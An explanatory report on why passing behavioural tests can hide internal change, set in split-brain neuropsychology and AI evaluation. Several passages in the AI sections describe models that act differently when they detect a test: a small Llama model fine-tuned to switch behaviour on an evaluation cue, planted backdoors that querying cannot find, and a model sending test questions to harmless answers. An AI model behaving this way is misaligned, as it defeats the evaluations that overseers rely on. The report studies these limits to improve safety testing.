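# When intact task performance hides a large internal change: what behavioural tests detect and miss, in brains and in AI models

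## What it means to change inside and still pass the tests

Doctors and psychologists judge a patient's brain largely by what the patient can do, and AI developers judge a model largely by its answers to test questions. Both methods observe only outputs, so they can miss an *internal change*, which is a change in how a brain or model produces its answers.

The best-known medical example is the split-brain patient. To control severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues note in *Split-Brain* (2020) that these patients behave in a socially ordinary way afterwards and report feeling unchanged, although nobody has systematically observed their everyday behaviour in much detail. The AI counterpart is a language model that a developer retrains. The retraining changes the model's internal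 settings, perhaps enough to change how it arrives at answers, but the model scores the same as before on a standard set of questions.

For both patients and models, four facts matter: what changed inside, which tests the system still passed, which added test revealed the change, and which changes no behavioural test detected. The last is the hardest to establish because identifying those changes requires evidence from inside the system.

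### Training, testing and looking inside

A large language model is a neural network, a program made of many simple units joined by connections of varying strength. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues describe the usual way of making one in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (2024). In pretraining, the model receives text, mostly from the web, and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and uses the error to adjust the connection strengths. Developers then usually *fine-tune* the model, training it further on a smaller set of data for a more specific purpose.

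Researchers score a model with a benchmark, a fixed list of questions with an agreed way of marking that yields a figure such as the percentage correct. Standard tests of memory, language and reasoning serve the same purpose for patients. In this report, a *test battery* is the fixed set of tests, of either kind, that people normally use to judge a patient or model. A *probe* is any behavioural test or condition added to expose what the battery leaves out.

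AI researchers often use "probe" in a different sense, for a simple classifier trained to read some property from a model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally while processing an input. To avoid confusion, this report calls that tool an *activation classifier*. It is one of the tools for *model diffing*, comparing the outputs or internals of two versions of a model to find what changed.

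An altered system may still pass its tests because of *compensation*, in which other parts take over or work harder after damage, or *degeneracy*, in which structurally different mechanisms produce the same output, with or without damage. A further complication in AI models is *evaluation awareness*, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and may then behave differently than it would elsewhere. This recognition may appear in what the model writes or only in its internal activity.

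### Three grades of hidden change

A simple example is a test of every possible sum of two two-digit numbers. There are 90 two-digit numbers, so the test has 90 × 90 = 8,100 questions. Four procedures score 100% on it. A lookup table stores all 8,100 answers and retrieves the right one. Counting starts at the first number and goes up by one as many times as the second number. Carrying from the right, the method taught in school, solves 47 + 38 by adding 7 and 8 to get 15, adding 4 and 3 to get 7, and raising that 7 to 8 for the carried ten. Adding from the left does the same three additions but starts with the 4 and the 3.

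| Procedure | 47 + 38 | 247 + 138 | Operations for 47 + 38 | First result along the way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup table | 85 | no answer | 1 | 85 |
| Counting | 85 | 385 | 38 | 48 |
| Carrying from the right | 85 | 385 | 3 | 15 |
| Adding from the left | 85 | 385 | 3 | 7 |

Suppose someone secretly replaces carrying with the lookup table. The answers change only for questions outside the battery, so this is an *out-of-range* change. One three-digit sum would expose it, but repeating the two-digit test would not, however many times it was run. With a real brain or model, nobody tells the tester which new kind of question to try, and no finite battery covers every input.

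Replacing carrying with counting changes how long addition takes but not the answers, however long the sum. A tester could detect the change by timing each sum. Counting takes 12 steps for 47 + 12 and 98 steps for 47 + 98, while carrying takes two small additions for the first sum and three for the second. A tester without a stopwatch could set a deadline instead. Counting would then start to fail on large numbers, so the change would show up in the answers.

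The swap from right-to-left to left-to-right addition is a *route-only* change. Answers and times match on every input, and only the intermediate steps differ. A tester who can interrupt the work after one step might still catch the change, since one procedure has the last digit by then and the other has a first estimate of the tens. If there is no output until the end, no behavioural test can detect the change, and someone has to read the intermediate values directly, which in a language model means reading the activations. Asking for an explanation of the steps is a weaker substitute, because the explanation is another output and may come from a different process than the sum did. Roger Sperry, who led much of the early split-brain research, found the same limit in his patients. He wrote in *Forebrain Commissurotomy and Conscious Awareness* (1977) that insofar as the two hemispheres do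 identical things, behaviour cannot prove that they are separate.

Real changes may not fit into a single grade. Even in the toy case, using the lookup table is faster than carrying, so timing the answers to the battery's own questions might have revealed the change.

### One spared task proves little

Damage can expose a route that intact performance hides. If the lookup table loses its row for 47, it fails on both 47 + 38 and 47 + 12. If the carrying procedure loses the ability to carry, it still gets 47 + 12 right but gives 75 for 47 + 38. Neuropsychologists have long used this reasoning to work out how healthy brains are organised. Their evidence comes from *lesions*, which are damage to part of a brain. The term also covers deliberately removing or silencing part of a model.

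Researchers look for a *dissociation*, in which one ability suffers while another survives in the same patient or model. A small lesion in the language hemisphere can destroy reading but spare conversation, as Sperry recalled in *Some effects of disconnecting the cerebral hemispheres* (1981). People with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems, according to Mahowald and colleagues.

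An ability that survives damage may be easier than the one that was lost, so its survival does not show that it runs on separate machinery. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of a person with a damaged knee who walks normally but cannot run properly. Walking also uses the knee but puts less strain on it. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, traces this concern to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who discussed in 1955 why damage to the temporal lobes (at the sides of the brain) impairs telling things apart by sight. Teuber argued that finding the same patients could still do this by touch would not show that the temporal lobes serve vision alone, because touch might be less easily impaired by damage. Tim Shallice later gave the plainer example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones,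 from which hardly anyone would infer two reading systems.

A patient or model with a serious loss can pass every item in a test battery if the items are easy enough. Compensation can also hide a loss. Davies points out that patients sometimes regain normal scores by using intact abilities in a new way.

One way to detect a hidden change is to keep the task the same and vary only the internal pathway it requires. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) touched a blindfolded patient's finger and asked for the matching spot on either the same hand or the other one. Only the cross-hand version requires communication between the hemispheres, so if a patient succeeds within a hand but guesses across hands, the cut connection is a more likely explanation than general difficulty with the task.

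### Double dissociation

Teuber's own remedy was to look for a second patient with the opposite pattern. In this *double dissociation*, each patient has lost an ability that the other has kept. Teuber also required the two lesions to be in different places, a condition that later cognitive neuropsychologists dropped.

Two memory patients illustrate the argument. After surgeons removed parts of both of HM's medial temporal lobes, he could not commit new events to long-term memory but could still repeat six digits in order. KF, who had a severe head injury, could recall only the first of two digits, yet learned new pairs of words normally. In the standard theory of the 1960s, information enters long-term memory through short-term memory. HM's case fits that theory, but KF's does not. When Shallice first heard about KF from his colleague Elizabeth Warrington, he told her the case was "theoretically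 impossible". The two cases moved opinion towards models with a second route into long-term memory.

Opposite patterns in two patients do not quite rule out task difficulty as the explanation. Two tasks might depend on a single mental resource, with Task 1 holding up under mild damage and then collapsing, while Task 2 declines steadily. A mildly damaged patient might then score 95 on Task 1 and 70 on Task 2, and a severely damaged one 20 and 40. Each patient is better at a different task, but a single resource can explain both patterns. Shallice therefore required that the first patient beat the second on Task 1 and lose to the second on Task 2. A single resource cannot produce that crossover, because whichever patient has more of it must do at least as well on both tasks, provided that having more never makes performance worse.

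Even a crossover leaves other explanations open. Both tasks might use the same two components, with each task relying more on a different one. Or there may be no separate components at all. Davies repeats Shallice's example of two patients with blind spots in different parts of the visual field. Each patient can see in the other's blind spot, although the cells responsible belong to one continuous map.

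### The objection from damaged networks

The most serious challenge came from artificial neural networks. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, studied a network that pronounces written words by way of their meanings and has no separate components for different kinds of word. Damaging the network still produced a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words.

The human pattern that the network mimics meets Shallice's crossover requirement. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, reports that patient CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while patient PW read 13% and 67%. In the network, removing 20% of the connections that lead from spelling towards meaning mostly impaired reading of abstract words. Removing 70% of the connections to a set of "clean-up" units, which refine a rough first guess at the meaning, impaired reading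 of concrete words more. Every connection takes part in reading both kinds of word, but the network comes to rely more on the clean-up stage for concrete words, which have more features of meaning, so damage in different places has opposite effects.

Bullinaria accepts the result but disputes its interpretation. The two damage sites contribute differently to the two kinds of word, so the disagreement with Plaut is largely about whether to call such sites "modules". In a small network, a single unit can contribute so much that it acts as a module by itself, and removing it produces dissociations in arbitrary directions. In simulations with larger networks, those double dissociations became single ones, in which irregular items always suffered first. Avoiding the artefact required tens or even hundreds of times more internal units than the task needed. Bullinaria also found that a fully distributed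 network can produce a real double dissociation when irregular items are common and regular ones rare, because frequency and regularity both protect against damage.

Malharin and colleagues tried a simpler design, with letters connected directly to meanings. They trained ten networks on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. When the links between letters and meanings were damaged, most of the 100 simulated patients did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. So lesions of one type in one place gave both patterns. The result is weaker than it sounds, because both kinds of word suffered in these networks and the researchers counted any network that did worse on concrete words, by any margin, as an opposite case. Bullinaria's worry about size probably applies too, since each word switches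 on at most four letter units, so losing one connection can remove a quarter or more of the direct input to a unit of meaning.

Davies reports a study by Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow, who trained one network to form English plurals and past tenses and then gave copies of it 13,720 different random lesions, each removing 1% of the connections. By their strictest definition, 126 lesions spared regular verbs and impaired irregular ones, and one did the reverse. Two damaged copies picked at random would therefore form a double dissociation, with one copy showing each pattern, about 1.3 times in a million.

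### What survives of the inference

These experiments refute the idea that a double dissociation proves the existence of separate modules. Davies argues that careful neuropsychologists never needed that idea, because they were inferring the best available explanation, as other scientists do. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, makes the point exact. Compare the theory that two systems do the two tasks with the theory that one system does both, and call the ratio of their probabilities the odds on two systems. Then:

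new odds = old odds × (chance of the double dissociation given two systems ÷ chance of it given one system)

The ratio in brackets measures how far the evidence should change opinion. Plunkett and Bandelow's figure of 1.3 in a million estimates the chance of the pattern given a single system, for one particular network and one kind of damage. A low figure alone doesn't favour two routes, because the pattern might also be rare in a two-route network. Comparing the two requires the same lesioning experiment on a two-route network. Even if the ratio favours two routes, other evidence may favour the single system strongly enough to outweigh it.

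Knowing where the lesions are can strengthen the case, which is a reason to bring back Teuber's original condition. AI models have an advantage over patients here, because the experimenter knows exactly what the lesion removed and can damage thousands of copies of the same network. A patient's brain is injured once, and usually nobody has tested it beforehand. Plaut also warned that a striking single patient may come from the edge of a distribution that nobody can see, since lesions of equal size varied in their effects in the network experiments.

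A single dissociation can be informative too. Nick Chater, who had worked with Bullinaria on damaged networks, points out that it strongly constrains theory if whole classes of model cannot reproduce it. The example is phonological dyslexia, a disorder in which people can still read familiar words but not made-up ones. One patient, WB, read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest invented ones. Some single-network models of reading have trouble producing this pattern under any damage.

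## What theory says a finite set of tests can establish

When a patient or model passes every test in a battery, researchers do not have the failure that a dissociation would give them to reason from, so they have to work out what the passes rule out. Statisticians treat this as a question of *identifiability*. If two hypotheses predict exactly the same data, researchers cannot decide between them by collecting more of that data.

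### Hypotheses that no test in the set can separate

In *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) applies this idea to AI safety tests and claims that behaviour alone cannot, in general, distinguish a model that is safe everywhere from one that is safe only when tested.

The argument starts from an *evaluation regime*, which is everything that fixes how a test runs: the questions, the instructions around them, the tools the model may use and the rules for follow-up questions. Testers observe only a finite set of conversations, however large the regime. A hypothesis about the model specifies how likely the model is to give each possible reply in any conversation, tested or not. These probabilities may depend on any cue in the conversation, including signs that it is a test.

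Each hypothesis assigns a probability to every possible test transcript. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the tester's moves and the model's replies. The tester follows the same protocol whichever hypothesis is true, so two hypotheses that give the same reply probabilities in every tested conversation also give the same transcript probabilities. Any method of choosing between them from transcripts then does no better than a coin toss. Such hypotheses form an *indistinguishable set*, and a pass shows only that one of the hypotheses in the set is true.

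The theorem assumes that testers see behaviour in only finitely many conversations, that some of the hypotheses considered have the model's behaviour depend on cues that accompany testing, and that at least two hypotheses agree in every tested conversation but differ elsewhere. The third assumption already contains most of the conclusion, so the main dispute is whether actual models are flexible enough to satisfy it.

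Suppose a simulated robot has to get past a lava field by a bridge. Every test layout has guardrails beside the bridge, but only half of the real layouts do. One robot always takes the bridge, while another takes it when it detects guardrails and otherwise cuts across the lava. Both robots pass every test, however many layouts are tried, but the second fails on half of its real crossings. It may have learned to use guardrails to decide when to take the bridge, without any intent to deceive.

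Language models are flexible enough to do the same. Ordinary fine-tuning on a small dataset taught Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, to output one harmless label when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and another when told it was in normal use. It did this without error on new questions, so a tester who always told it that it was being evaluated would have seen only one of its two modes. When these instructions were reworded, the model usually gave the wrong label or none at all. The demonstration proves that such a model can exist and is easy to make. It doesn't show that training would produce one unintentionally, because the training examples spelled out both modes. A tester could also expose this model by repeating a single question under the other instruction.

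How far conduct can differ between tests and real use depends on how much the conversations give away. Santos-Grueiro derives an upper limit:

gap in average harm ≤ B × √(2 × I)

Here B is the greatest harm one reply can do on the chosen scale, and I is the mutual information between the conversation and its setting, which measures how much can be learned from the conversation about whether it is a test. If I is zero, the gap is zero, provided the same conduct counts as equally harmful in both settings.

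A related limit, which is easier to interpret, depends on how well tests can be distinguished from real use. Suppose half of all conversations are tests, and the best possible guesser could correctly label 60% of conversations as test or real use. The failure rate in real use can then exceed the rate in tests by at most 20 percentage points. If the guesser is right only 50.5% of the time, the limit is one point, but that is still a thousand times a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. Tests meant to rule out rare failures therefore need to be almost perfectly disguised. Santos-Grueiro concedes that nobody can usually calculate the mutual information for long conversations, and cites evidence that current models already recognise tests at better than chance.

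### How much a clean result is worth

Finite tests can miss a rare failure even when the model has no cue to exploit. If a failure occurs independently on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n trials catch it at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 and 1,000 trials, this comes to about 1%.

Solving the same formula for the failure rate gives an upper bound on it. After 1,000 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%, because any higher rate would produce no failures in 1,000 trials less than 5% of the time. The rule of three approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output.

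| True failure rate | Chance that 1,000 trials show no failure | Chance that 10,000 trials show no failure | Trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | under 0.01% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 90% | 299,572 |

Kaur examined eight public test sets, the largest of which has 2,100 questions. That is plenty for failures that happen once in a hundred trials but too few for those that happen once in a thousand.

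Kaur also uses the odds form of Bayes' theorem to calculate how much a test with no failures should change our beliefs. For example, we can compare the hypothesis that a model fails at a given rate with the hypothesis that it fails half as often. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, a run with no failures on AdvBench reduces the odds of the higher rate against the lower one by a factor of nearly 14. If the higher rate is 1 in 10,000, the same result reduces the odds by less than 3%.

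Detecting a difference between two versions of a model takes even more data. A tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that the failure rate has halved from 1% to 0.5%. With the AdvBench prompts, the chance is about 23%.

These figures hold only if every prompt is an independent trial, but test writers often produce many variants from one template. If 1,000 prompts consist of groups of 25 variants, with a correlation of only 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 300 independent prompts, and the 0.3% bound rises to roughly 1%.

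More seriously, the bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The tests therefore differ from ordinary use, but they were designed to represent deliberate attacks, and this comparison does not measure how well they do that.

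Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car rarely tested in snow and then bought in a snowy region. Suppose a fault appears on 1 in 100,000 test inputs but on half of real ones. After 1,000 random tests, the tester has almost certainly seen no failures and cannot tell this system from one that never fails. The real failure rate is 50% for one system and 0% for the other, so an estimate of 25% would be wrong by 25 points for either. Srivastava proves that any method of estimating the rate from the test results must have an average error of about 12 points or more on at least one of the two systems.

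In the worst case, choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't help. If the inputs that trigger a fault are scattered as though at random, a tester who asks 1,000 questions has at most a 1% chance of finding a fault that affects 1 input in 100,000, however they choose the questions. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant changes that no tester could find efficiently by querying it.

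### The inheritance from Turing

In *Beyond Behavior*, Konigsberg (2026) traces AI's reliance on output tests to Alan Turing. In 1950 Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with an imitation game, which a machine passes if an interrogator cannot tell its conversation from a person's. Konigsberg sees this proposal as a rule of evidence under which only behaviour counts, though most commentators treat it as a practical shortcut. Konigsberg argues that AI benchmarks inherited the rule.

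The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that an enormous table pairing every possible input with a suitable reply could converse like an intelligent person without doing any reasoning. This is the standard counterexample to treating a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark as evidence of reasoning. People make such broad claims about language models because a single system can now take tests in almost every subject. Early developers made more modest claims. IBM's researchers described Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, as only a chess machine.

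Psychology once had a similar rule. In 1913 John B. Watson called for a science of observable behaviour alone, and behaviourism dominated academic psychology until the late 1950s. Konigsberg argues that psychologists could explain language and problem-solving only once they accepted that they could infer and test internal processes. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of block figures and asked whether both showed the same object. The response times, unlike the answers alone, suggested that people were turning a mental image, because the times rose by about one second for every 60 degrees of rotation between the figures.

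The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than Konigsberg draws from it, because response time is also behaviour. One of the AI examples also supports a narrower conclusion. When researchers inserted an irrelevant sentence into school maths problems, the scores of GPT-3.5 and other models of the time fell, in some conditions by more than 20 points. This is still a behavioural test, because the inserted sentence is a probe and the researchers observed only answers, although Konigsberg counts it as stepping outside the behavioural framework. The drop does not settle which process produced the answers, since a system that does reason can also be distracted. Both cases are reasons not to trust the score on a fixed set of tests, but better probes can fix much of that problem. Block's table is a harder case because it is constructed to have a suitable reply to every probe.

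Konigsberg accepts that, under conditions like the tested ones, engineers need to know only whether a system works. But under new conditions, a system that applies general principles may keep working where one that matches memorised cases fails.

### The assumptions behind a test result

Interpreting even a simple capability result requires some theory of how the model produced its answers. Suppose a developer tests whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and it answers every question expertly. A lookup table of those questions and answers would produce the same transcript but be useless on any other question. If the model instead fails every question, it could still have full knowledge of the subject, provided it recognised the test questions and sent them to a component that returned harmless answers.

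Nobody thinks that current models work in either of these ways, but the reasons for dismissing them come from outside the transcripts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a table covering every possible 1,000-token input would need 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ entries, far more than any computer could store. A table for 1,000 test questions would fit easily, so the tester must instead assume that the model never saw the questions in training, which is reasonable if they were kept secret. Secrecy also makes the second story less likely, although a model might still recognise a test by its style. Testers should state their assumptions, because people who start from different ones will draw different conclusions from the same result.

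Knowing how a model was trained can shrink the indistinguishable set further. If a developer knows the fine-tuning data and nothing in it separates tests from real use, the developer has less reason to suspect that fine-tuning taught the model to treat them differently. The model might still have learned to do so in pretraining. The general argument that training favours simple rules over conditional ones is weaker, because the Llama demonstration needed only ordinary fine-tuning and little data.

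Assumptions about where failures lie can make rare failures practical to measure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) starts from the observation that language models' failures follow systematic patterns. Its method learns which kinds of input a model tends to get wrong and samples those more heavily, so estimating a rare failure rate takes fewer trials. The experiments used families of school maths problems and three small models. The method would not help in Srivastava's worst case, where the failures have no pattern.

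*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) studies fine-tuned models that typically show no failure in 2,000 trials, and notes that this does not establish a failure rate of zero. Fine-tuning changes the scores that a model assigns to each possible next token. ALE pushes those scores in the opposite direction until the failure is common enough to count, measures the failure rate before it starts to level off, and works back to the rate in the fine-tuned model before the push. This avoids the need for a huge sample but assumes that the failure rate responds predictably to the push. The paper warns that extrapolating from a hand-made fit in this way would be reckless. ALE also requires access to the token scores, which an ordinary user may not have.

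One good probe can provide as much evidence as thousands of routine questions. Kaur imagines a team of attackers who would get harmful output from a dangerous model nine times in ten and from an acceptable one only once in ten. If one such attack fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If routine prompts produced harmful output from the dangerous model once in 1,000 tries, and from the acceptable one half as often, it would take about 4,400 trials without harmful output to lower the odds as much. If the attackers would succeed nine times in ten against both models, a failed attack would not change the odds.

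These success rates are illustrative. To measure real ones, testers need a positive control, a reference model known to have the fault. For an internal change, a developer could alter a copy of the model and check whether the probe detects the change. The result could still mislead if the model under test recognises the probe and the altered copy does not.

### What the theorem adds to the problem of induction

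The theorem's core claim, that a finite test cannot rule out every rival hypothesis, adds little to David Hume's eighteenth-century argument that past observations cannot guarantee the next one. Hume's argument applies to bridges and medicines as much as to language models. A bridge that has carried a thousand lorries might collapse under the next. Engineers trust the bridge because they have a theory of how steel carries loads, and because the next lorry is much like the others.

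The usual practical answer to Hume's problem of induction is to sample at random, so that the untested cases resemble the tested ones. But unlike a bridge, a person can respond to the presence of an inspector, and a model can likewise respond to signs of a test. The untested conversations then differ from the tested ones in the feature that controls the model's behaviour, and repeating such tests only confirms how it behaves under test. A developer in this position gains more from drawing test questions from real use, or from removing the signs of a test, than from adding more tests of the same kind.

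The theorem applies to hypotheses that predict different behaviour for at least one input. It doesn't cover changes that affect only how a system reaches its answers, such as adding from the left instead of from the right. Even testing every possible input would miss these changes, because the answers stay the same.

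## Patients with separated hemispheres

Sometimes a change seems not to affect performance only because nobody has tried the right test, as happened with split-brain surgery. The surgery cuts the corpus callosum, which contains about 190 million nerve fibres (Brown and Paul, 2024, *The corpus callosum and creativity revisited*). For roughly two decades, most experts believed that a surgeon could cut all of these fibres with almost no effect on what the patient could do.

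That belief rested largely on the work of Andrew Akelaitis, a physician who examined more than two dozen patients in the early 1940s, after surgeons had cut all or part of their corpus callosum. He gave them many kinds of tests and found no consistent loss that he could attribute to the cut. Earlier doctors had blamed damage to the callosum for problems such as losing the ability to read or write, or to recognise objects by touch with one hand. According to *Interhemispheric relationships* (1969), by Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph Bogen, Akelaitis's results and similar findings in animals persuaded the field that damage to the surrounding tissue had caused those problems, which left one of the largest structures in the brain without a known function.

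Akelaitis probably missed the change mainly because his tests let the same information reach both hemispheres. Each hemisphere receives visual input from the opposite side of the point of gaze, and it mainly receives touch from and controls the opposite hand. In most people only the left hemisphere controls speech. A patient who can look around freely quickly brings any picture or word into both halves of the visual field, so the left hemisphere gets the information needed to name the picture without any of it crossing the callosum.

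Some of the cuts were also incomplete, and in the 1940s nobody could scan a living brain to check how much a surgeon had cut. Gazzaniga noted in a 1988 chapter that researchers had only presumed the cuts were complete even in the Californian patients of the 1960s. Unlike free viewing, which could have hidden the change in all of Akelaitis's patients, incomplete surgery could explain only some of the cases. Nobody can now say how many, but recent evidence suggests that a very small remnant of the callosum might have been enough to hide the change.

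### Showing a picture to one hemisphere

Gazzaniga, Bogen and Sperry described a better test in *Observations on Visual Perception after Disconnexion of the Cerebral Hemispheres in Man* (1965). Ordinary measures again showed little change, since the patient's IQ and temperament were the same as before. The experimenters asked him to keep his eyes on a central point, then flashed a picture to the left or right of it for 1/100 to 1/10 of a second. The eyes need about 1/5 of a second to start moving towards a new target, so the picture disappeared before he could bring it into the other half of his visual field. He then used one hand to pick out a match for the picture.

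With his right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, he was correct nearly 100% of the time for pictures on the right. For pictures on the left, he did no better than chance with the same hand, and he said he had picked "the blank one". The remark makes sense if the hemisphere that produced it had received no picture.

Testing only the right hand cannot distinguish a patient with separated hemispheres from one who is blind on the left side, so researchers also need to test the left hand. In the classic finding, as de Haan and colleagues describe it, patients deny having seen anything on the left but can still pick out the correct object with the left hand. The picture has therefore reached the brain but has not been transferred to the hemisphere that controls speech.

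There were fewer clues in everyday life. A complaint about sustained reading came only late, and control of the hands partly recovered after the surgery. This recovery helped the patient but made the probe's results less clear, because the probe requires each hand to depend on one hemisphere.

Tests that don't flash pictures can also expose the split. Loring, Meador and Lee (1989), in *Differential-handed response to verbal and visual spatial stimuli*, gave a 33-year-old patient known as JM many common clinical tests and let him look at the material for as long as he liked. They restricted only how he answered, having him do each test once with each hand wherever possible. In the Token Test, a patient follows spoken commands to point to coloured shapes or move them. JM scored 34 out of 44 with his right hand and 7 out of 44 with his left. When he had to learn a string of eight digits and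 point to them in order on a card, he scored 23 out of 24 with his right hand and 3 out of 24 with his left.

The left hand's greater clumsiness does not explain these scores, because JM could point to single numbers well enough with either hand and did better with the left on visual and spatial tasks. He also did better with the left on a test of sustained attention, catching 24 of 26 target letters with that hand and 15 of 23 with the right. This is a double dissociation between the two hands of one patient, rather than between two patients.

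Free viewing hides a split brain only when the patient may also answer in any way, because whichever hemisphere is better at the task can then supply the answer. To detect the split, a test has to restrict the sensory input, the form of the response, or both.

### Social ordinariness

Bogen called the patients' normal conduct "social ordinariness", and Brown and Paul list it first among his four features of the split-brain syndrome. The others are the failure of information to cross between the hemispheres, the hemispheres' different specialities, and compensation that develops over time. By that description, sensitive tests can find weaknesses that do not show in ordinary social contact.

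There are exceptions, mostly soon after surgery. The MIT Press Reader's *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness* describes a meeting with a woman who answered a question about her seizures by holding up two fingers of her right hand. Her left hand reached over and forced them down. After several more tries, she held up three fingers on one hand and one on the other, and said that her left hand often did things on its own.

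Longer-lasting effects may be too mild for anyone to notice in conversation. In one experiment that Brown and Paul review, researchers showed patients a short film without dialogue that used music to suggest loss and death. The patients described it more concretely than people with typical brains did, used fewer emotional words and did not interpret its symbols. The cut might explain these differences, but so might the patients' years of severe epilepsy.

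### Each patient as their own control

Bekir and colleagues tested four patients who had undergone the operation as adults. Three, TJ, LJ and NR, had complete cuts. In the fourth, BT, the surgeon had left about one centimetre of the splenium, the rearmost part of the callosum, intact to avoid complications. The researchers used simple bedside tasks such as counting fingers held up to one side, locating a touch, and naming an object by feel. Most of the tasks, including the touch test, had some trials that one hemisphere could do alone and others that needed a transfer between the two.

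The researchers counted a patient as disconnected on a task only if the patient did better than chance on the same-hemisphere trials and no better than chance on the crossed ones. The same-hemisphere trials take the place of a healthy comparison group. The gap between the two kinds of trial gives a simple measure:

disconnection score = share correct within a hemisphere − share correct across hemispheres

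With her eyes covered, TJ located a touch correctly in 26 of 26 trials when she answered with the touched hand, but in only 4 of 30 when she had to show the matching place on the other hand. Her score is 26/26 − 4/30 = 0.87, close to the maximum of 1. Guessing among four fingers would give seven or eight correct answers in 30 on average, and her four are within the range that guessing can produce.

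| Patient | Corpus callosum | Months since surgery | Touch located, same hand | Touch located, other hand | Disconnection score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TJ | fully cut | 34 | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 | 0.87 |
| LJ | fully cut | 26 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0.75 |
| NR | fully cut | 6 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 0.50 |
| BT | about 1 cm left | 70 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 |

Scores on a standard test would have been a misleading guide to which of these patients had disconnected hemispheres. BT, who showed no sign of disconnection, scored below average on repeating strings of digits forwards and backwards. TJ and LJ, two of the patients whose hemispheres could not share information about touch, scored in the low-average to average range.

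An extra control helped to rule out a problem with TJ's left hand. She made the correct gesture with that hand in only 4 of 12 trials when the experimenter named it aloud, but in 9 of 9 when she could copy the experimenter. The hand could make the movements, so the spoken instruction was probably not reliably reaching the hemisphere that controls the hand.

Most of the trial counts are small, partly because the experimenters stopped when a patient became frustrated. With so few trials, one answer can change a borderline result. NR named three of five objects placed in his left hand, which the study counts as chance performance (p = 0.058), while BT named four of five and passed (p = 0.007). These p-values assume that a guess is right 20% of the time, which is reasonable only if the patient knows which five objects are in use. A patient who did not know would guess right far less often, and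 three correct names would then suggest that some information had crossed between the hemispheres. TJ's touch result is much firmer because it rests on 56 trials.

### Mistaken explanations

In another task, patients arrange coloured cubes to match a printed pattern. People with a complete cut usually do this better with the left hand, because the right hemisphere is better at spatial work. When TJ tried with her right hand, she could not form a two-by-two square and kept making a row of three with one cube left over. She said that something was wrong with her vision, but she then quickly completed five of six patterns with her left hand, which suggests that her vision was not the problem.

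TJ also insisted that she felt nothing when the experimenter put an object in her left hand, although she had located touches on that hand without error. De Haan and colleagues describe a similar case in a patient known as Joe. When researchers flashed the word "Texas" to the left of his gaze, he drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, and his comments showed no insight into why.

TJ's explanation about her vision is an anecdote, and the comparison behind it is limited because the experimenters tried only two patterns with her right hand. But it is consistent with the anatomy. Her spoken account came from the left hemisphere, which had no direct access to what the right one was doing, so she gave a plausible reason for a failure whose cause she could not observe. Patients' reports that they feel unchanged after surgery are weak evidence for the same reason. An examiner who relied on patients'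 explanations would have looked for an eye problem in TJ and for a numb hand.

### Practice, and a centimetre of callosum

NR, whose callosum surgeons had cut completely, did not show the expected result on the cube test, completing all eight patterns with each hand. His family said that he regularly did similar exercises at home as part of his rehabilitation, which may have trained the weaker hemisphere to do the task by itself. Alternatively, both hemispheres may have been good at spatial work before the operation. The cube test works only if one hemisphere is bad at the task. The touch test avoids this problem because, however well each hemisphere can locate a touch, the one that controls the answering hand still needs to receive information about where the touch was. NR was right only three times in eight on that test.

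BT's case is a more serious problem for behavioural testing because no task revealed his operation. Bekir and colleagues expected him to pass the visual tasks and fail the others, since the splenium normally carries visual information. He counted fingers correctly on both sides, judged whether the numbers on the two sides matched in 9 of 10 trials, located every touch across hands, and made every pattern and gesture with either hand. The researchers first examined him 70 months after surgery and found the same outcome when they gave him a full set of tests about a year and a half later.

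Brain scans showed a similar pattern. Santander, Bekir and colleagues, in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (2025), measured functional connectivity, which is how closely activity in different brain areas rises and falls together. In patients with complete cuts, the usual links between the hemispheres had largely broken down. In patients with partial cuts, they remained widespread. This was true even of BT, whose hemispheres still worked together in much the usual way although he had lost most of his corpus callosum. The behavioural tests did not detect the missing fibres, but they may have missed little that mattered for these tasks.

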